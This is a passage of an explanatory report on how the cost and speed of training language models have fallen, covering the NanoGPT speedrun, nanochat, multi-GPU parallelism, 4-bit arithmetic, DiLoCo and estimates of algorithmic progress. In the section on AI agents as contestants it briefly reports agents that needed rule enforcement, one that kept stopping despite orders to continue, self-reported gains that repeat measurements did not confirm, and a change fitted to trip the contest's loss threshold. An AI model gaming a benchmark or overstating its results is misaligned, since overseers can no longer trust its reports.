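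METR cites analyses by Gundlach and Parker Whitfill that both estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019, or roughly 30-fold over seven years. The speedrun gained as much in two years partly because its first contributors were adopting ideas that researchers had already published. METR used an AI program to help sort the records by the origin of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Inventions became more common later, when there were fewer existing ideas left to copy.

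### Muon, an optimizer that evens out updates

The best-known invention from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of the change separately for each weight, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once.

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, and often a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. An ordinary update then mostly changes the network in the few directions with large singular values. Muon makes the update's singular values roughly equal, so the network also changes meaningfully in the weaker directions.

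At each training step, Muon first averages the new gradient with recent ones. It shrinks the resulting matrix until no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times. The formula uses only matrix multiplication and addition, which GPUs do quickly, but its effect on each singular value s is

new s = 3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

If two of the singular values start at 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0.82 and 0.34 after one round and 0.68 and 0.71 after five, so the ninefold difference has almost disappeared. Muon then multiplies the matrix by the learning rate and uses it to update the weights.

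The results don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan's team found that this hardly matters. They chose the three constants to raise small values quickly, so that five rounds would be enough. Calculating the singular values exactly would have made the optimizer too slow to be useful.

Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Its developers say it needs about two-thirds as much training text as Adam in the speedrun and adds less than 2% to the training time. It doesn't help with every weight. Karpathy uses Muon for the large matrices inside the network but keeps Adam for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

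### More parameters without more arithmetic

One change to the architecture let the network store more information with little extra computation. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each token collect information from earlier tokens. The pieces of information it collects are called values, and the network normally computes them with matrix multiplication.

In December 2024 a contestant added value embeddings, extra tables that store a learned list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The network looks up each token's list and mixes it into that token's values. These lookups add almost no FLOP, so the tables can be very large. In Karpathy's 2026 model they add about 150 million parameters. In the speedrun, the change cut the record from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes.

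### Attention over a sliding window

Attention can take a lot of arithmetic because the network compares each token with every earlier one. The early speedrun programs limited this arithmetic by cutting the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, but this left almost no earlier text to compare with tokens near the start of a piece.

In November 2024 a contestant switched to sequences of about 64,000 tokens. Comparing every token in such a sequence with all the earlier ones would take about 2 billion operations. Comparing each token only with those in a window of at most 1,024 earlier tokens reduces this to 67 million. The window slides along the text, so tokens nearly always have plenty of context.

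The contestant used FlexAttention, a newly released part of the programming library PyTorch that skips the unwanted comparisons efficiently. The record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a 30% reduction. METR considers this a fairly shallow contribution because most of the difficult work was in the library. Five days later, another contestant cut the time to 4.66 minutes by starting with a short window and widening it during training.

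### From three hours to under two

Karpathy's own software for training language models is called nanochat. Its leaderboard has a more demanding target than the speedrun, GPT-2's CORE score, and allows changes to the training text. The time to reach GPT-2's level fell quickly after January 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 hours | starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | 8-bit arithmetic |
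| 5 February | 2.76 hours | batches twice as large |
| 3 March | 2.02 hours | different training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 hours | more changes found by an AI agent |

At $24 an hour for all eight GPUs, the run of 9 March cost about $43, a thousandth of GPT-2's original cost. The last row comes from *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the software. The guide gives the wrong cost for that run, so its time is less certain than those in the other rows.

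The first improvement was to use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones in most matrix multiplications. Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so the program scales each matrix so that its largest number fits the available range. It then rounds the scaled numbers, multiplies the matrices and undoes the scaling. The rounding makes each training step slightly less useful, but the GPU completes steps faster. Karpathy also switched to a slightly larger network and trained it on less text per parameter. Together the changes saved only 4.3%, even though H100s can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

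Doubling the batch to about a million tokens cut the number of steps from 14,889 to 7,226. With the same eight GPUs, each step took almost twice as long, so training time fell by only 5%. Karpathy had chosen the original batch size for a much smaller network and found that larger networks work better with larger batches.

Switching the training text to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset made the biggest difference, saving 27%. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a user suggested it. The speedrun can't show this kind of gain because its training text is fixed.

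The scores also depend on luck. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was just above GPT-2's 0.2565, but three of the seven models scored below GPT-2. A difference of a few minutes between two single runs therefore means little. Entrants are also asked to report the loss on unseen text, which varies less but can't be compared if the dataset changes.

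### Small models and larger ones

A method can save time on a small model without helping on a large one. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work at larger scales, especially those that put extra restrictions on the network.

In October 2024, his team scaled the speedrun program up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size. The larger model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233. Karpathy's earlier replication had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same version of the program was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as its starting point. The first comparison measures cost and the second measures speed, but they suggest that much of the gain, though not all, carried over to the larger model.

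Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but some speedrun methods didn't help. One optimizer setting had a different best value in a larger network, and he concluded that developers should check settings tuned on small networks at the size they want to train.

Muon has the best record outside the contest. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two much larger language models, adopted it. This shows that experienced teams expected it to help, but not how much time it saved them. Measuring that would require training large models with Muon and with Adam and tuning each equally well, because a badly tuned Adam would exaggerate Muon's advantage.

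The speedrun also rewards savings that are useful only in the speedrun. Contestants once used a software setting that cut about three seconds from a three-minute run but needed about 25 minutes of preparation, which the clock didn't count. The organisers banned it in early 2025. One second is more than 1% of a 1.43-minute run, so contestants now have reason to pursue details that would hardly affect a run of several weeks.

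### AI agents as contestants

When a training run takes minutes, an AI agent can try hundreds of changes without human help. Karpathy built autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training program, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the result improves. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent ran these experiments on a small network that trains in about five minutes. When applied to a larger network, the changes cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

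Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically choosing a network's design and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Both points have some merit. The second round, which reached 1.65 hours, added two architecture changes that people had already introduced in the NanoGPT speedrun. Finding and adapting such ideas goes beyond adjusting settings, but it isn't inventing them.

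By April 2026, AI agents had four records on the speedrun's list, each shared with a human. One agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human ones. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much direction people gave the agents.

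Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a fuller account of what agents do in such contests. The company entered two agents in a separate speedrun track that fixes the network and text and counts training steps instead of time. The agents, one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, while the best human entry at that point needed 2,990.

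This 2% improvement took about 14,000 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid, that would cost about as much as training GPT-2 did in 2019, although Prime Intellect used otherwise idle chips. The agents also had a lot of help. They could read other contestants' work, and people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, neither agent improved on the starting point.

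The two agents had different weaknesses. Opus kept stopping to ask for instructions, despite orders to continue, and was idle for about 22 hours in the first session. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped but could spend hours on small adjustments to the same settings. Both tended to add new components without checking whether the old ones still helped. In one case, removing components saved about 20 steps.

People then moved ahead of AI agents again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer and older models over 153 runs. The starting point was 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. It had reached 3,010 after the first 24 hours, so about half of its improvement came from working beyond the first day.

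METR (2026) tested agents on the main speedrun, which is scored by time, and compared their costs with people's. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 to speed up a program that ran in about 86 seconds. After METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky results, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models had made no real progress, though their own records showed some.

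METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. People could therefore have matched Opus's result for about $3,300. The agents spent most of their budget on experiments, which METR thinks they ran inefficiently. The estimate for people is very uncertain and leaves out the contestants' computing costs and the work behind the published research they used.

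The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, though he described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He particularly liked a faster way of loading training text, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. He rejected other changes as too closely fitted to the target, including one that stopped updating part of the network as soon as the loss came within about 0.001 of 3.28. That saves time in the contest but is little use to someone who wants a better model.

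The agent on Karpathy's leaderboard gained 11%, compared with about 1.5% for METR's agent, but it had an easier starting point. That leaderboard was less than two months old, while contestants had been improving the speedrun program for almost two years.

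## The largest language models, and where the added speed went

GPT-2 became about a thousand times cheaper to train because the goal stayed the same, but the companies that build the largest language models keep raising their goals. Their machines have become far faster since 2020, yet a large training run still takes weeks or months because the companies use the extra speed to train bigger models on much more text.

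### Four training runs

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020. It never announced how long this took, but *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) gives 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail about Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, respectively, and Reflection later did the same for Beam.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Beam (2026) |
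|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 405 billion | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPUs | 10,000 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| Days | 15 | about 78 | 54 | 22 |
| Useful FLOP per GPU per second | 2.5 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^14 |

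The 78-day figure for Llama is Meta's total of 30.84 million GPU-hours divided by the size of its cluster. At the same speed, that cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about 16 hours. Llama has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on 52 times as much text, so most of the extra computation came from training on more text.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. It needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, and DeepSeek used the saved computation, and much more, to train the model on more text.

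Beam took the same compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but finished 2.5 times sooner, using three times as many GPUs. Each of Beam's GPUs had more than twice the peak speed of DeepSeek's but did less useful arithmetic per second than DeepSeek's did, partly because of the failures and the communication fault that Reflection described. Meta had similar trouble, recording 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, or about one every three hours.

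### More chips, better chips and longer runs

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so higher spending explains most of that growth. The match is approximate because the performance-per-dollar trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

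Spending covers both extra chips and longer runs. The step from GPT-3 to Llama can be split further:

121 times the compute = 1.6 times the chips × 5.3 times the days × 14 times the useful arithmetic per chip

The factor of 14 combines an eightfold rise in peak speed with a rise in utilisation from 20% to 35%. GPT-3's cluster was very large for 2020, so this comparison understates the growth in chip numbers for most developers.

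Clusters have grown much larger since. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* counts 550,000 chips there, all newer than the H100. If the whole site could work on one model as efficiently as Meta's cluster did, it would finish Llama's training in 21 hours and GPT-3's in ten minutes. The critical batch size alone would probably prevent that. Developers can instead use the capacity for larger models, several runs at once or answering users.

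The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the largest runs use a rising share of those chips.

### Dividing a model among chips

Goyal and colleagues had put a full copy of ResNet-50 on every GPU. Meta couldn't do that with Llama, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta divided the work in three ways at once.

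In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the network can continue. This happens about four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different group of layers. Each chip passes its output to the next chip and later receives a gradient back from it. Data parallelism is the batch-splitting used for ResNet-50, except that each copy of the model is now spread across many GPUs.

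Meta trained Llama on 16,384 GPUs. They ran 128 copies of the model, each split into 16 pipeline stages, and each stage used a group of 8 GPUs for tensor parallelism. A training step took about six seconds. The last column below is a rough calculation from Llama's published dimensions, assuming 16-bit numbers.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data received per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
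| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer, for every sequence of text | about 240 GB |
| Pipeline | Outputs of a group of layers, and their gradients | Twice per sequence | about 1 GB |
| Data | Gradients and updated weights | Once per step | about 13 GB |

Tensor parallelism moves by far the most data, and its communication is the hardest to overlap with computation because the next operation needs the result. The eight GPUs in one of Meta's servers could each receive about 450 gigabytes per second from the others, so the exchange took about half a second per step. The network between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second, so the same exchange would have taken nearly five seconds, almost doubling the length of each step.

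Pipelines have a different weakness, which is that the later stages have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the early stages run out of work before the end. In the simplest schedule,

idle share = (stages − 1) / (pieces of the batch + stages − 1)

With four pipeline stages and a batch cut into 12 pieces, chips are idle 20% of the time. With only four pieces, they are idle 43% of the time. Adding copies of the model without enlarging the batch leaves fewer pieces for each pipeline. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. The drop was small partly because Meta used a better schedule, in which each GPU handles several smaller groups of layers.

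The stages also need to take the same amount of time, since the others have to wait for the slowest one. In a test based on DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reduced the imbalance between stages to under 1%, which made training about 4% faster.

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, a small network called a router picks a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every such layer. The traffic depends on the text, and many chips may send tokens to a popular expert at once. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. NVIDIA uses network hardware that spreads packets over all available routes and slows the senders before a queue overflows. It also overlapped almost all of this exchange with computation, for a gain of 8%.

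### Why 72 chips share a fast network

Eight GPUs are too few to hold all the experts of a large model, so much of the expert traffic in a cluster of eight-GPU servers has to cross the slower network. NVIDIA's newer systems use NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in one rack, so an engineer can spread experts or matrix multiplications over up to 72 GPUs before that traffic has to leave the rack. In a rack of GB300 chips, the 2025 version of Blackwell, each GPU can receive about 900 gigabytes per second from the others, compared with about 100 over the network between racks. The next generation, Vera Rubin, doubles the NVLink speed to 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, according to NVIDIA (2026).

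Racks still have to exchange gradients and pipeline outputs, but these transfers are much smaller, as the table shows. More memory per chip also reduces traffic. NVIDIA attributes part of the GB300's advantage over the earlier GB200 to its larger memory, which lets developers split a model among fewer chips.

A chip can also spend time waiting for its memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and using it for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore needs to use each weight it reads for about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Large training batches make this easy for the big matrix multiplications, but other operations, such as rescaling a layer's output, do only a few calculations per number however large the batch is.

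Engineers reduce this waiting by fusing operations, so that the chip does several calculations on a number before writing it back to memory. NVIDIA combined fusion with a change that let the GPUs run a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the CPU. Together, these changes made training 8% faster in the DeepSeek-V3 test and 93% faster for GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model. The smaller model's operations were shorter, so overheads had taken up a larger share of its training time.

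### Arithmetic with smaller numbers

Storing numbers in fewer bits helps with both problems. If each number takes half as many bits, the chip can read twice as many numbers per second and the links can carry twice as many. Arithmetic can also be faster. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell GPUs perform 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and the GB300 performs them three times as fast.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's matrix multiplications and found, in tests on smaller models, that the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run. DeepSeek kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as the router and the embeddings.

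Four bits are harder because they allow only 16 patterns. The usual format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Suppose a matrix contains the values 0.04, −0.11 and 0.24, and a 12 elsewhere. If the program scales the whole matrix so that 12 becomes 6, the three small values become 0.02, −0.055 and 0.12, which all round to zero.

NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, instead gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale. If the three small values are in a block without the 12, the program can divide them by 0.04 and get 1, −2.75 and 6. Only the second needs rounding, to −3. Multiplying by 0.04 then gives 0.04, −0.12 and 0.24, which are close to the original values.

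NVIDIA used this format for every language model in a round of benchmark tests in November 2025, but kept the last few training steps in 8 bits to recover accuracy. These tests were too short to show whether rounding errors build up over months of training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a longer run, in which NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and got results close to those of an 8-bit run. This longer run is better evidence, though the model used less than a thirtieth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B.

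### Ten minutes for Llama 3.1

The tests are part of MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, they measure the time from the start of training until a model reaches a set quality. Entrants repeat each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. For language models, the remaining error is very roughly 5% either way.

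The tests have grown with the industry's goals. They once included ResNet-50. In 2025 a test based on Llama 3.1 405B replaced one based on GPT-3, because MLCommons (2025) wanted a model closer to the state of the art. The DeepSeek-V3 test followed in June 2026, and by November the Llama 405B test was no longer on the list.

In November 2025, 5,120 Blackwell GPUs completed the Llama 405B test in 10 minutes. In June 2026, Microsoft's Azure completed it in 7.07 minutes with 8,192, which was 1.4 times as fast with 1.6 times as many GPUs. The software had changed between the two rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding GPUs. Within the 2025 round, doubling the number of GPUs from 2,560 to 5,120 cut the time from 18.79 to 10 minutes, a 1.9-fold speedup.

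The DeepSeek-V3 test gives a longer series, all from the November 2026 round. The figures come from NVIDIA, Hardwareluxx and Google, and the last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time.

| Chip | Number | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 69 |
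| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

Up to about a thousand chips, adding more shortened the test almost proportionally. From there, using ten times as many GB300s made it only 5.8 times faster and took 72% more chip-time. A Rubin chip did about twice as much work as a GB300 in this test, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 times as much in the round's other six tests.

The benchmark covers only a tiny part of a full training run, so it doesn't support NVIDIA's claim that such clusters can compress "standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". The 10-minute result took 853 GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million to train Llama itself, though on older chips. Even at their full 4-bit speed of about 9 × 10^15 operations per second, 5,120 Blackwell GPUs could have done less than a thousandth of Llama's training computation in ten minutes. At 40% of that speed, the 8,192 GPUs in the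 later test would need about 15 days to do all of it.

The quality target is also low. A loss of 5.6 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 270. The small models in the NanoGPT speedrun have to reach 1 in 27, although they train on different text and divide it into tokens differently.

Short tests also exaggerate the importance of the start of training. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran the Llama test on a single GB300 rack, as it reports in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. The test took 475 minutes with the standard settings, 158 after the company shortened the warm-up, and 50 after it also reduced the batch size. In a real run of about a million steps, warm-up takes a tiny share of the time, so shortening it would save almost nothing.

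The rack's best run used at most 60 GPU-hours, while Azure's record used 965, about 16 times as much. Large batches let Azure use thousands of chips at once but increased the total chip-time. Some of the difference also comes from the warm-up and the rack's newer chips.

### Training across distant sites

The usual methods need fast links because they exchange data at every step. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative in *DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the text for many steps, such as 500. The sites then average their weight changes and use the result to update a shared set of weights, from which they all continue.

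Suppose a weight starts at 2.00 and ends at 2.10 at one site and 2.06 at another. The average change is +0.08. DiLoCo treats this change as one large gradient and applies it with momentum, so part of the change carries over into the next round.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, each site receives about 40 gigabytes in a 16-bit exchange, which takes 32 seconds over a 10-gigabit link. If a training step takes five seconds, exchanging data at every step would leave the chips waiting 86% of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps would reduce the wait to about 1% of the time.

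The copies' weights diverge between exchanges, and averaging them could undo some of what each copy learned. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, eight copies that exchanged data every 500 steps did as well as ordinary training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

Later methods reduced the traffic further. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) sends one part of the model at a time, compresses it to 4-bit numbers and lets training continue during the exchange. This avoids a burst of traffic and cuts the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. *MuLoCo* (2025) uses Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun, for the steps between exchanges.

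*Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025) found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew, and that it tolerated larger batches. The largest models in the study had 10 billion parameters. Prime Intellect had already used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model of the same size, on a trillion tokens with up to 112 GPUs on three continents.

The largest example so far may be *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.5 times as much as GPT-3 but only an eightieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has published a DiLoCo run near the size of the largest models, so it is unclear how much quality the method would lose at that scale. The method also leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so a large developer would mainly use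 it to combine sites when no single site has enough chips.

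## How fast training algorithms for language models have improved

Training compute alone understates how fast language models have improved, because better methods get more learning out of each FLOP. Researchers use "effective compute" to account for both the amount of compute and the efficiency of the method. Suppose a developer needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a year later a new method reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^20. The new method is four times as efficient. With 10^21 FLOP, it should produce a model as good as one trained with 4 × 10^21 FLOP using the old method, so the run's effective compute is 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the developer also used five times as many FLOP, effective compute would be twenty times that of the original run.

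The factor of four is hard to measure for real models. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and hardly anyone retrains an old method at modern scale to measure its performance. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Most authors call this gain algorithmic progress, although it usually includes the effect of better training text.

### Fitting a formula to published models

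Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted one formula to the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on standard collections of text:

loss = E + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the network and the amount of text grow. Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year. Effective tokens are calculated the same way, with a separate growth rate. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of size, while the effect of better methods comes from comparing models of the same size across years.

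Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so gains in the two multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective tokens every 12, effective compute would grow by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8 in two years, doubling every eight months. The actual fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

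Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though the data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold saving. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so larger training runs still contributed more than better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that the trend doesn't mean a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

The researcher Parker Whitfill also criticised the formula's assumption that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with little compute have the best methods, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, called this problem potentially devastating for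 his own paper and accepted that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Most of the recent tests of language models stop being useful within a year or two, because the models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, according to each model's capability and each test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Many models took several tests, so early models can be compared with recent ones that never took the same test.

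The team then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a given increase in compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the members of a family differ in size but share a training recipe. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, though three families from one company are a narrow base. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

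yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k change the answer a lot. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute seems to have helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to methods. The researchers could not explain the difference.

They also checked more directly how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, and their central estimate was a factor of 10 a year.

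### The cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher used this kind of comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took models from 2023 to 2025, with capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each capability level, he kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through those records. Across the levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his judgement of the levels gives about 60-fold, so the compute needed halves roughly every two months.

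Such trend lines often rest on a few models. Ho notes that the line for one capability level implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Levels 30, 35 and 40 on the index give more believable rates of 16- to 26-fold a year, according to the discussion under the full version of Scher's post.

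| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, formula | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct check | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, expectation for the following year | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges aren't equivalent because the first is a 95% interval, the middle two show the spread of the estimates, and Scher's is an 80% interval that also draws on earlier research.

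Ho's best guess in the review is a tenfold improvement a year across all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says the guess could easily change. He gets a lower figure, 2 to 5 times a year, from comparing two models. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

If training algorithms became 10 times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe, given how similar the two networks are.

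### Retraining the old networks

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They first took a small modern version of the Transformer, the attention-based architecture from 2017 that most language models now use. They put older parts back into this 3.6-million-parameter model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

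Most parts made little difference. Changing how the learning rate falls during training improved compute efficiency by less than 5%, a newer function inside each layer by 17%, and a newer way of representing the order of tokens by 44%. Moving the step that rescales values inside the network improved it by 87%, and simplifying that step by another 9%. If the gains multiplied, a Transformer with four old parts would need about 3.5 times as much compute as one with the new parts, but it needed 1.33 times as much. An old part tested on its own can look worse than it was because the parts around it don't suit it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

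They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For each design they fitted

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−exponent)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss no model can remove. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. To match a Transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold.

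The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at around 10^15 FLOP and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. The first version of the paper reported 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Including published estimates for better training text, better division of text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brings the small-scale total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023:

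| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Two recommendations about how to spend extra compute changed the balance between network size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into a larger network. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found with their model Chinchilla that a larger share should go to text, so the same increase in compute would mean 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. Following Kaplan's advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

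The total works out to a 2.1-fold improvement per year from 2012 to 2023. Because the savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each one's share on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer and the new balance account for 88% of the total.

### How compute growth can look like invention

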